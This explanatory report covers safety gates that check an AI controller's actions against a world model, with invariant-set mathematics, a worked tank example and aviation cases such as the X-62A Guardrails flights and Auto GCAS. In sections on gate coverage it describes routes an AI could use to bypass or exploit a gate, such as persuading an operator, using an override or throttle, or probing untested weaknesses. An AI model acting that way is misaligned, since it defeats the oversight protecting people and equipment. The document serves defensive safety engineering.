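# Where models are good enough to certify an AI's actions indefinitely

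## What a domain must supply before an AI's actions can be certified

A gatekeeper, or gate, is a component between an AI system and the equipment the AI controls. The AI proposes an action, such as opening a valve or speeding up a motor. The gate uses a model of the equipment to predict what the action could lead to, then passes, changes or blocks it. If the model is right and the gate lets through only actions that leave a safe way to continue, the equipment stays safe no matter how many actions the AI takes or how bad its proposals are.

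In the wider practice, which control engineers call run-time assurance, a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback supervise a controller that nobody has verified. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety argument does not depend on how the supervised controller works, so the controller can be a human pilot or a neural network. The argument gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not redo it when they install a new version.

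That is much of the attraction for AI, since proving anything about the behaviour of a big neural network is hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Dalrymple (2024) proposed gatekeepers for uses such as balancing electricity grids. Some supporters hope to extend the method to general-purpose AI. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before and put verification tools and cybersecurity first. The thesis's later aims still include a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup, certified together.

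How much a gate can guarantee depends on its domain, because engineers' models vary widely in quality across aircraft, power grids, chemical plants, robotic laboratories, financial markets, road traffic and the body's response to insulin. This section sets out what the mathematics requires, so that these domains can be compared.

### The gate and its three inputs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general design. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, according to the world model, the AI's behaviour meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does.

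For a physical system, the world model is usually a dynamics model, which tracks the system's state, meaning the quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how it will evolve. For a reactor, these would include its temperature and contents. The specification is then a list of safe limits on those quantities.

The verifier can try to prove before deployment that a trained network will behave acceptably from every plausible starting condition, or it can run alongside the AI as a gate and check each action as it is proposed. Checking one action in one known situation is a much smaller task, but the verifier has to finish before the action is due.

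The verifier is the least domain-specific of the three inputs. AI systems can search for a proof, and a small trusted program can check the result. Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust in the result depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. People who know the aircraft or the reactor have to supply both.

Some domains can supply better world models than others. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each would give if it worked. A black-box simulator trained on data sits near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models formally proven to simplify the laws of physics without leaving out anything that could happen rank higher still. Hand-built engineering models, like those for aircraft controllers, belong near the top. But the researchers doubt that anyone can hand-write an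 accurate enough model of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems.

### Two ways that checking single actions fails

Suppose each action that passes a check has a 99.99% chance of being safe, and failures are independent. The chance that n such actions are all safe is then 0.9999^n, which is about 37% for 10,000 actions and roughly 1 in 22,000 for 100,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 actions in under three hours.

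Better checking slows the decay but doesn't stop it. A 99% chance of surviving 10,000 actions would require a failure rate of about one in a million per action, and the next 10,000 actions would lower the odds again. These figures assume that failures are independent. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per action, the chance of a clean run could stay at 99.99% throughout if all the failures had a single shared cause, but a failure within 10,000 actions would be certain if each possible failure ruled out the others.

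The other problem, which is unrelated to probability, is that an action can leave a system within its safe limits but unable to avoid leaving them later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the limit "do not touch the wall" for about another 14 milliseconds, but no brake can stop it in time. Every action that led to this point can pass a check of the present state, or even of the next one.

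Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that meeting the constraints now does not guarantee meeting them later, because from some acceptable states every course of action eventually violates them. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that an ordinary program that breaks a rule can stop and raise an error, but a controller that has let a car get too close to a wall cannot go back and try something else.

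### Invariant sets

The cure for both troubles is to check membership of a smaller set than the safe limits. Write x for the state, u for the action, w for the disturbance (every outside influence, plus whatever the model gets wrong) and f for the dynamics model, so that

next state = f(x, u, w).

Let W be the range of disturbances that the guarantee allows for. An invariant set S is a set of states, all within the safe limits, with this property:

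for every x in S there is an allowed action u such that f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W.

In the definition, "there is" comes before "for every" because the action is sent before anyone knows which disturbance in W will occur, so a single action has to work for all of them. In state x, the gate therefore passes an action u only if f(x, u, w) is in S for every w in W. The definition ensures that at least one such action exists for every x in S, so the gate always has an action it can permit.

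The step from here to an unlimited number of actions is ordinary mathematical induction, which Mitsch and Platzer break into three claims: the system starts in the set S, every step that begins in S ends in S, and every state in S satisfies the safety requirement. The first two claims imply that the system is in S after one step, then after two, and so on for any number of steps. The third implies that it is safe throughout. The length of the argument doesn't depend on the number of steps.

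The gate's guarantee doesn't depend on probability, so risk doesn't compound with each step. Even if the AI proposes something disastrous every time, the gate will replace each proposal. The model or the disturbance bound could still be wrong, and the earlier arithmetic applies to that risk. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, this is again 37%, but here it is a lower bound, because a model can be briefly wrong without anything bad happening.

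To test membership of S quickly, engineers use a barrier function, h(x), which is non-negative exactly on the invariant set. It works as a measure of remaining margin. In discrete time the test is that h(f(x, u, w)) ≥ 0 for every w in W. Schoellig and colleagues give a stricter version, here without the disturbance:

h(f(x, u)) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function that starts at zero and satisfies α(r) ≤ r. Choosing α(r) = r/2, for example, lets the system give up at most half its remaining margin in one step, and half of a non-negative margin is still non-negative. When a proposal fails the test, the gate can search for the action closest to it that passes. A gate of this kind is called a safety filter, and it leaves good proposals untouched.

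Many physical models run in continuous time, with rates of change in place of steps. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the theory to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a set is invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere on its boundary. At the edge, in other words, the margin must not be shrinking. The modern condition applies inside the set as well:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

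If α(h) = 0.1h, with time in seconds, the margin can shrink by no more than about a tenth of itself each second. It stays at or above its starting value times e^(−0.1t), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* that people often quote Nagumo's condition without the regularity conditions that make it true. For example, suppose the safe states are all x ≥ 0 and we choose h(x) = x³. At the boundary, x = 0, the slope of h is zero, so dh/dt is zero whatever the system does, and the condition holds. Yet a system with dx/dt = −1 crosses the boundary and leaves the safe set. With h(x) = x, which describes the same set, the condition fails for this system, as it should.

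Finding the set often takes the most computation. One method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes the largest possible invariant set on a grid of states, but Schoellig and colleagues warn that the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 grid points per quantity, two quantities need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. A barrier function takes less computation but generally covers only part of the largest set. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) describes the search for a suitable one as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all cases quickly. Engineers can also build the set from a backup manoeuvre. Running the gate is usually easy once it has a set or a barrier function.

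### A tank, worked in full

In one example, a tank must always hold between 20 and 100 units of liquid. At each step, an AI chooses an inflow u between 0 and 10 units, and an amount d between 2 and 5 units, which nobody controls, drains away. If the current level is L, the next level is L + u − d.

The gate has to work for both the largest and the smallest possible drain. If 5 units drain, the next level is L + u − 5, which is at least 20 only if u ≥ 25 − L. If 2 units drain, the next level is L + u − 2, which is at most 100 only if u ≤ 102 − L. The gate therefore allows any inflow from 25 − L to 102 − L that is also within the pump's range of 0 to 10.

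| Level now | Inflow the gate allows | Possible next levels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 to 10 | 20 to 28 |
| 23 | 2 to 10 | 20 to 31 |
| 25 | 0 to 10 | 20 to 33 |
| 60 | 0 to 10 | 55 to 68 |
| 92 | 0 to 10 | 87 to 100 |
| 96 | 0 to 6 | 91 to 100 |
| 100 | 0 to 2 | 95 to 100 |

If the AI proposes an inflow of 9 at level 96, the gate can cut it to 6, the nearest allowed value.

At every level L from 20 to 100, some allowed inflow keeps the next level between 20 and 100. The inflow must be at least 25 − L, which is never more than 5 because L is at least 20, so the pump can supply it. The inflow must also be at most 102 − L, which is never less than 2 because L is at most 100, so meeting this limit never requires a negative inflow. The two requirements cannot conflict, because 25 − L is always less than 102 − L. The whole range is therefore an invariant set, with barrier function h(L) equal to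 the smaller of L − 20 and 100 − L, and by induction the tank never leaves it.

Here the invariant set fills the safe limits, which is unusual. If a long pipe makes each inflow arrive one step after the AI orders it, the invariant set becomes smaller than the safe limits. The state now needs a second number, p, for the liquid already in the pipe. A level of 20 with an empty pipe is within the limits, but the next level will be between 15 and 18 whatever anyone orders, so a gate that checked only the current level would miss the problem. The invariant set now contains only the states where L is between 20 and 100 and L + p is between 25 and 102.

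If the simple tank springs a leak, so that 12 units drain at every step, the gate can no longer keep the level in bounds. At level 20 the gate requires an inflow of at least 5, but even with the pump at its maximum of 10, the next level is 20 + 10 − 12 = 18, which is below the minimum of 20. The proof is still correct, because it guarantees that the level stays between 20 and 100 only if the drainage stays between 2 and 5, and the leak violates that condition.

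A smaller leak that raises the drainage to 8 causes a different kind of failure. The gate, still using its old bound, may allow an inflow of 5 at level 20, and the tank then drops to 17. A gate with the right bound would have prevented this by requiring an inflow of at least 8. A correct gate exists for any maximum drainage up to 10. No gate can work if the drainage stays at 12, because the tank loses at least 2 units a step even with the pump at full power. A tank that starts at 100 is below 20 by the 41st step. So a disturbance bound has to be true and small enough for the available controls to counteract.

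### Seven tests for a domain

A domain must meet seven requirements before an AI's actions can be certified. Five come from the definition of an invariant set: sensors to measure the state x, enough science to specify f, evidence for the range W, agreement on the safe limits, and equipment that can carry out an allowed action. The other two come from outside the definition. The AI must have no way around the gate, and the formula must continue to describe the real system.

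1. Do sensors measure the state well enough? Dalrymple, listing what an early application should look like, ruled out areas where the main difficulty is getting detailed enough measurements. How much is enough depends on the system, and for the tank it is surprisingly little. Suppose the level sensor can be wrong by 39 units either way and reads 60. The true level could be 21, which calls for an inflow of at least 4, or 99, which allows at most 3, and no inflow serves both. With an error of 38 units an inflow between 3 and 4 does, and the guarantee survives. Mitsch and Platzer treat the harder case, in which sensors cannot see some of the quantities that matter and the monitor has to infer them from the others.

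2. Has anyone bounded the model's error? Hobbs and colleagues are blunt that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. The usual remedy, which Schoellig and colleagues adopt, is to fold the error into the disturbance w and prove safety for all values up to some size. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model in much the same spirit: the model should carry its own uncertainty, and any safety method rests on assumptions, whether or not it spells them out. Both points are fair, but an honest bound can be too wide to use. An engineer who can say only that the tank loses between 2 and 12 units a step has an accurate model and no invariant set. Human behaviour raises this problem most sharply. The same paper suggests modelling people by a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for every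 one of them, which works only where the set is small enough to leave the AI something to do.

3. Do disturbances stay within a known bound? Plenty of engineering models, including the one in Adhikary and Dey, describe noise by a Gaussian bell curve, which has no largest value. An engineer can draw the line at five standard deviations, which such noise crosses about 6 times in 10 million steps. Over a million steps, less than twelve days at one a second, there is then a 44% chance of at least one crossing. One crossing may do no harm if the system is far from its boundary at the time. Still, a guarantee built on such a bound is a probability that wears away. A physical ceiling is better evidence: a drain of a given width, below a given depth of liquid, can pass only so much.

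4. Have people agreed on the safe limits and written them in measurable terms? "The two aircraft stay at least 30 metres apart", an example from Hobbs and colleagues, becomes a formula in their positions without any loss. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" does not, because whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the conversation and because people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues add a warning about stand-ins. A measurable proxy may track harm well in normal use and come apart from it once a capable system optimises against it. Who sets the limits matters as well as how, and the paper would ideally leave that to collective deliberation.

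5. Does a fallback exist from every permitted state? Switching off is the obvious candidate and often the wrong one. Cutting the power to a self-driving car's controller in motion is not safe, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, and closing the tank's inflow at level 20 takes the level below the limit at once. No fixed inflow works at every level, since a level of 20 needs at least 5 and a level of 100 allows at most 2. A rule that depends on the level does: add 5 at 60 or below, and nothing above 60. Timing counts too. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can fully make up for a bad command if it replaces the command before it reaches the machinery. The fallback need not always come with a proof in advance: Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can take the proof's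 place, even with a backup controller that sometimes issues unsafe commands.

6. Does the gate cover every action that matters? Dalrymple and colleagues make it a core feature of the approach that the verifier approves any output of the AI, and they want the model to include every effect relevant to the specification. Suppose the tank's AI can also open a drain valve, or send a message that persuades an operator to open it. Then the bound of 5 units no longer describes an outside influence, because the AI can change it. A second pump under another company's control would cause similar trouble. Gaps can lie below the software: the paper recalls that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

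7. Does somebody keep the model up to date? Drains corrode and pumps wear out. Run-time monitoring can catch part of this, by comparing what happened with what the model allows. In the tank, the old level plus the inflow minus the new level gives the drainage, and a result of 12 exposes the leak after one step. Whether that is soon enough depends on the margin. At level 20 the first evidence of the leak is a tank already out of bounds. At level 60, even if the AI had added nothing, the level would be 48 when the alarm came, and full inflow would hold it within limits for fourteen more steps. Then someone has to find the hole or work out a new bound. Drift that stays inside the old bounds will not trigger an alarm at all, which may be harmless for years and then stop being so.

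Some failures of these tests are easier to fix than others. Money can buy better sensors and more frequent recalibration. Adding a missing fallback may require redesigning the equipment. If nobody can state a bound on what people will do, it is unclear whether any amount of engineering can provide one.

### What "indefinitely" means

Hobbs and colleagues write that a properly assured mechanism guarantees safety "for all time", whichever controller it supervises. This is literally true of the model, because the induction has no last step. The proof applies equally to a gate that has run for ten years and one that started this morning. "Indefinitely" here means that the proof sets no time limit. The guarantee may still lapse, because its conditions are facts about sensors, pipes and people, and Dalrymple and colleagues caution that a designer's assumptions "may hold only part of the time".

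Even a brief lapse can do lasting damage. If the drainage exceeds its bound for one step while the tank is at 60, the level stays between 20 and 100 and the guarantee resumes. If the same thing happens at level 20, the level falls outside the set and the induction no longer applies. Some barrier functions can help the system recover. Ames and colleagues show that when the condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) also holds in a region around the set, a controller that satisfies it steers the system back after noise or modelling error has pushed it out. This is useful for a tank that can tolerate a minute at 18, but it comes too late for a car that has already hit a wall.

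The guarantee also does not cover whether the AI achieves anything. Control theorists distinguish safety (bad things do not happen) from liveness (good things eventually do), and an invariant set concerns only safety. A gate that held the tank at 60 forever would satisfy the guarantee even if the factory downstream were undersupplied.

Operators can also set a time limit. Dalrymple and colleagues describe deploying an AI for a fixed period, after which it must pass verification again or operations shut down or move to a safe mode. This shortens the time over which the assumptions must hold and requires someone to re-examine them, but the safe mode must last as long as the re-examination. Simply stopping is not a safe mode for the tank, because with the inflow closed and the drain still open, the level falls from 100 to below 20 in 17 to 41 steps.

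## Aircraft: flight limits and ground collision

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a manoeuvre that a computer can begin at any moment. Aircraft otherwise suit a gate well, because the equations of their motion are old and well tested, and limits such as a minimum altitude are plain numbers. In September 2024 a fighter jet flew with a gate that closely follows the design in the last section.

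### Building a safe set from a turn

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the gate, Guardrails, and its tests on the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental flight controllers. Singletary and colleagues know of no earlier flight of a controller based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary has a commercial stake in the result as chief executive of 3Laws, which develops products based on this theory.

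The Guardrails model has eight state variables: roll, pitch and heading angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate, and load factor (the g-force the pilot feels). That is too many for the grid-based reachability method, so Guardrails tests only the current state, by simulating a backup manoeuvre from it, instead of computing the whole invariant set.

The manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, to whichever side is shorter. Write φ(t, x) for the state that the model predicts after t seconds of this turn, starting from state x. Let h be non-negative when the aircraft is within its limits, and let h_b be non-negative when the turn is complete. With a simulation T seconds long, the margin m is

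m(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), the lowest value of h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T }.

If m is zero or more, the whole turn stays within the limits and ends with the aircraft flying level, away from the boundary. In the model it can then fly on forever, so a finite simulation can support an indefinite guarantee. The states that pass this test form an invariant set, because if the turn passes from one state, the rest of the turn passes from each later state.

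The backup turn needs a lot of room. In a steady level turn at bank angle b and speed V, the load factor is 1/cos(b) and the radius is V²/(g tan b), where g is the acceleration of gravity. At 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank produces a load of 2 g and a radius of about 2,350 metres, while a 75-degree bank produces 3.9 g and a radius of about 1,090 metres. A pilot flying straight at a boundary at that speed, with a backup turn banked at 60 degrees, therefore has to start turning at least 2,350 metres away, plus the distance the aircraft covers while rolling into the bank. The same team's earlier tests used quadrotor drones, which have an easier fallback because they can brake and hover. Theirs stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a virtual wall.

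Guardrails does not wait for the margin to run out and then seize the controls. It mixes two commands continuously:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β max(0, m)).

The constant β sets how close to the boundary the aircraft must be before the backup noticeably changes the command. If β is 1, λ is under 1% at a margin of 5, 37% at a margin of 1 and 100% at zero. Suppose the pilot demands a roll rate of 50 degrees per second towards the boundary, and the backup calls for 20 degrees per second away from it. If λ is 0.8, the command sent is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20 = −6, or 6 degrees per second away from the boundary.

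At the edge of the set, the pilot's command has no weight, and the simulation has already shown that the backup alone keeps the aircraft inside. Singletary and colleagues use this to prove that the blend keeps the modelled aircraft in the set whatever the pilot does. The usual barrier-function filter searches for the safe command closest to the pilot's. That requires working out how the margin changes with each state quantity, which takes a lot of computation here. The blend needs only the margin itself, but it is less precise, since near the edge it dilutes harmless commands along with dangerous ones.

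### What happened in the air

The team flew 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, with a human pilot trying to exceed the limits. In the altitude test, the pilot started just under 21,000 feet and tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. In the position test, he flew straight at a geofence, a boundary drawn only on the map. Guardrails banked the jet until it ran parallel to the fence, and for about the next 25 seconds it counteracted his aggressive attempts to roll across.

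Later tests combined the limits. In one, the gate banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it off the fence. The pilot flew away, got full control back, then turned hard towards the fence again with the nose down. Guardrails turned him back again and let him pull up from the altitude floor, but capped the command at 4 g. Another test involved repeated attacks over ten minutes.

The altitude and geofence limits held throughout, but the g-force limits did not quite. The team had set them at 0.2 and 4 g, and when the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured g-force went over by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforces these limits in a simpler way than the others, by capping the command. That would be enough if the aircraft responded as the model predicts:

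dN/dt = (u − N)/τ,

where N is the load factor, u the command and τ a time constant. Under this equation N approaches a command of 4 and never passes it. The real actuators, which move the control surfaces, are more complicated, and N did pass it. Singletary and colleagues suggest capping the command a little lower or modelling the actuators in more detail.

The overshoot endangered nobody, but it qualifies their statement that Guardrails satisfied the prescribed constraints in all tests. The measured altitude and position stayed within their limits, while for g-force only the commands did. The overshoot is also a small, clear example of a correct proof about a slightly wrong model.

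Fourteen successes alone would be weak evidence. Even if they were independent random trials, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. The case for Guardrails therefore depends mostly on the proof and the model.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the aircraft as a point mass and assumes there is no wind. It sets sideways slip and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) to zero. It has no equation for airspeed because Guardrails commands only the roll rate and the load factor, not the throttle.

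Wind could matter a good deal at a geofence. At 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank, the first 90 degrees of the backup turn take about 18 seconds. In that time, a wind of 20 metres per second blowing towards the fence would carry the jet about 370 metres closer to it than the model predicts. Guardrails repeatedly reruns its simulation from the jet's measured position, so the simulation includes drift that has already happened but not drift still to come.

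Airspeed is a worse omission, because the fallback depends on it. The lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed. A jet that can produce at most 3.9 g at one speed can produce slightly less than 1 g at half that speed, which is too little to hold its altitude even with the wings level. Hard turns also slow the jet. Singletary and colleagues mention rapid speed losses in some tests and propose limits on angle of attack and pitch to prevent them.

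They acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the model. To defend the model, they cite theory on controlling complicated machines with simple models, which has worked on drones and on walking and hopping robots. That theory may well extend to the F-16, but they do not calculate an error bound for the F-16 model. Their proof therefore covers only the case where the disturbance, as described in the last section, is zero.

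The filter in these tests also supervised a human pilot, not an AI. This makes no difference to the proof, but in practice a human pilot with a test card challenges the limits he has been given, while an optimising controller might find weaknesses that nobody thought to test, such as letting the speed decay before turning towards the fence. The closest published work on AI is an earlier simulation study by the same group, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), which applied a related filter to a neural network that had learned to fly by trial and error. It used a more detailed VISTA model, which engineers had fitted to flight-test data and which included time delays. The filter kept the simulated aircraft within the constraints after the researchers had tuned its parameters.

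### The ground collision system

Operational F-16s already carry a much older gate, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control when a pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, often because a hard turn has caused a blackout or disorientation. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a profile of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested the system, the recovery starts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The pilot has full control until the recovery starts, and the autopilot has full control during it. Unlike Guardrails, the system doesn't blend their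 commands.

The pitch equation in the Guardrails model gives a rough idea of how much height the pull-up needs. At constant speed V and with the wings level, a 5 g pull from a dive of angle d loses

(V²/g) × ln((5 − cos d)/4).

At 200 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 134 metres of height pulling out of a 30-degree dive and 480 metres pulling out of a 60-degree dive. It rolls upright first, losing another 173 metres for each second this takes in the steeper dive. An error in the predicted delay therefore matters as much as a large error in the terrain profile.

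By the latest count, Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli arm of Lockheed Martin, the system's co-developer, gave that figure at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The system reached the F-35 in 2019 and will soon be installed on Israeli F-16s. The US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

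These were real emergencies, so they are better evidence for a fallback than any staged test, but they are not evidence for a guarantee. AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths. That is excellent for human pilots, who very rarely fly at the ground, but a system that an untrustworthy AI may test repeatedly needs to be much more reliable. If the AI dived at the ground 100 times, with an independent 98% chance of surviving each dive, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.98^100, or about 13%.

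### The ACAS X proofs

Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs about collision avoidance between aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a family of systems that warn a pilot of an approaching aircraft and advise a climb or descent. These systems rely on a lookup table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) reports that the table has 29,212,664 regions in a five-dimensional state space, with at least half a trillion cases to consider, and rules out verifying it directly.

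Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues found a way round this in 2015. They ignored the table at first and worked out the geometric region in which a given piece of advice is safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their theorem, here with L for the safe region:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol.

The part before the arrow assumes that some simple initial conditions hold and that the current advice starts in its safe region. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of". In each round the system either issues new advice, which must pass the test L, or leaves the old advice in place. The pilot then chooses an acceleration consistent with the advice, and the aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and "nocol" means that no collision has happened. This is the invariant-set argument again, with L in place of the set S.

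When Jeannin and colleagues compared these regions with the version of ACAS X then in development, they found cases in which the system's advice conflicted with the theorem. The proof gives no assurance in those cases, so engineers should look at them. The comparison is useful because it finds such cases in a table too large for anyone to read. A conflict does not necessarily mean a crash, however. In the simplest form of the theorem, L contains only advice that stays safe with no further advice, so a later correction might still keep the aircraft apart.

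The proof depends on several simplifications. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes the geometry, in which each aircraft sits inside a cylinder shaped like a hockey puck and the encounter takes place in a vertical plane. The proof also assumes that the pilot responds within a set time. In the original model, the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

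That last assumption is the doubtful one, since the other pilot may also see the danger and swerve the wrong way. The 2021 work on collision avoidance games drops it and treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions, perhaps confused ones, and the advice must work against every move the model permits. This brings the proof closer to the definition of an invariant set.

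ACAS X also looks good in simulation. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* reports that MIT researchers replayed the exact geometry of the January 2025 mid-air collision near Washington with several avoidance systems, and only the helicopter version of ACAS X consistently prevented the crash. But they tested only one encounter, and the simulated pilots followed the system's advice, which real pilots can ignore. A gate over an AI pilot would have to carry out the advice itself, which would at least remove the uncertainty about human reaction time.

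### Safeguards when an AI flies

The AI flights on the X-62A used a different kind of protection than Guardrails. According to AFRL, AI agents flew the aircraft 12 times in December 2022 against simulated opponents. In September 2023, they flew dogfights against human pilots in real F-16s. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025).

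Training provided some of the safety. The early agents beat human pilots five times out of five in simulation, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety guidelines. The simulations also lacked rules against overloading the airframe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the developers added these rules before live flight. Such training makes bad commands rarer but does not prove that none will occur. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, also told the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), that real flight differed somewhat from simulation.

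A second layer, the "safety trips", sat between the AI and the aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation news service, describes it as a system from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. He credits the trips with making each test no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, even with what he called "completely unproven robots" at the controls.

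The human safety pilots were the last layer of protection. Each could disconnect the AI independently, but none had to during the dogfights. The testers also limited what they asked of the AI, starting with defensive manoeuvres. Edwards AFB reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Altogether, this is an ordinary and effective form of run-time assurance. But it relied on human pilots, so the flights provide little evidence of how long an AI could safely fly without one.

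*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines how such safety layers would work together in a planned test where a neural network flies in formation behind another aircraft. A run-time monitor prevents collisions, the X-62A's safety trips act as a second monitor, and a human safety pilot watches the wingman aircraft's behaviour, ready to take control at any time. The analysis covers only a proof-of-concept flight. It requires the testers to plan and simulate every scenario in advance, and it assumes that the lead aircraft keeps to reasonable speeds and turn rates.

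Testing has since moved closer to a full gate. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" on the X-62A that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set. Kohler's announcement, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, doesn't explain how the rules work or how often they took effect. In a parallel programme, AI agents used an infrared sensor to find airborne targets and flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). By July an AI agent was also flying a converted standard F-16 with a switch that, according to DARPA (2026), lets the pilot choose between human and AI control.

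### How far aviation passes the seven tests

Aviation comes close to meeting all seven requirements when a single aircraft has to keep clear of fixed boundaries. Safe limits are the easiest requirement to meet because a limit such as a floor of 18,700 feet is unambiguous, though limits of this kind can't determine whether a combat aircraft should fire. Measurements of the aircraft's own motion are good, but measurements of its surroundings are weaker because a terrain profile made last year doesn't include a mast built since then.

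Test pilots have flown the fallbacks many times, but they don't work from every starting state. The Guardrails turn assumes that the aircraft is upright, so an AI flying inverted would first need Auto GCAS's roll, and a proof that covers the roll. The turn can last indefinitely only in the model, because fuel isn't among the eight state quantities and a real jet eventually has to land. This hardly matters with a safety pilot aboard, but an uncrewed aircraft would need a chain of fallbacks that reaches a runway.

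Model error and wind are the clearest gaps in the Guardrails proof, and both look repairable. If forecasters can guarantee winds below 50 metres per second, the drift in the first 90 degrees of that 60-degree banked turn is at most about 925 metres, so moving the fence in by a kilometre would roughly cover it. Over a desert test range, that is a small loss of airspace. Flight tests could measure the actuator overshoot, but someone would then have to redo the proof with the measured error included.

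The motion of other aircraft is harder to bound. No aircraft can turn or climb harder than its wings and engine allow, but a gate that has to cover everything an intruder could physically do must keep a wide distance. An aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour covers the 2,000 feet of those dogfights in little more than a second. Airliners can keep a wide distance, but an AI in a dogfight has to fly closer, so this kind of gate won't work there unless the opponent is also following rules.

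The gate's coverage depends on how engineers connect it. Guardrails leaves the throttle to the pilot, which is reasonable for a person but would give an AI a way around the gate. Auto GCAS has a pilot override, according to Defence Blog, and an AI must not be able to use it. Faults can also arise in the systems that carry out approved commands. In April 2026 a YFQ-42 Dark Merlin, a prototype uncrewed fighter, crashed because of a glitch in its newly designed autopilot, its maker's president says in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A gate that approved every command would not have prevented the crash if the autopilot then failed to carry them out.

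Keeping a proof up to date depends on how much work it takes to redo. A fighter's weight changes with its fuel and weapons, and its software changes far more often than its airframe. The original ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, too much to repeat for every update. The 2022 work on geometric proofs automatically generates the explicit formula for the safe region from the planned trajectory, which makes redoing the proof each time the aircraft changes more realistic.

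## Power grids: frequency, voltage and models that missed real events

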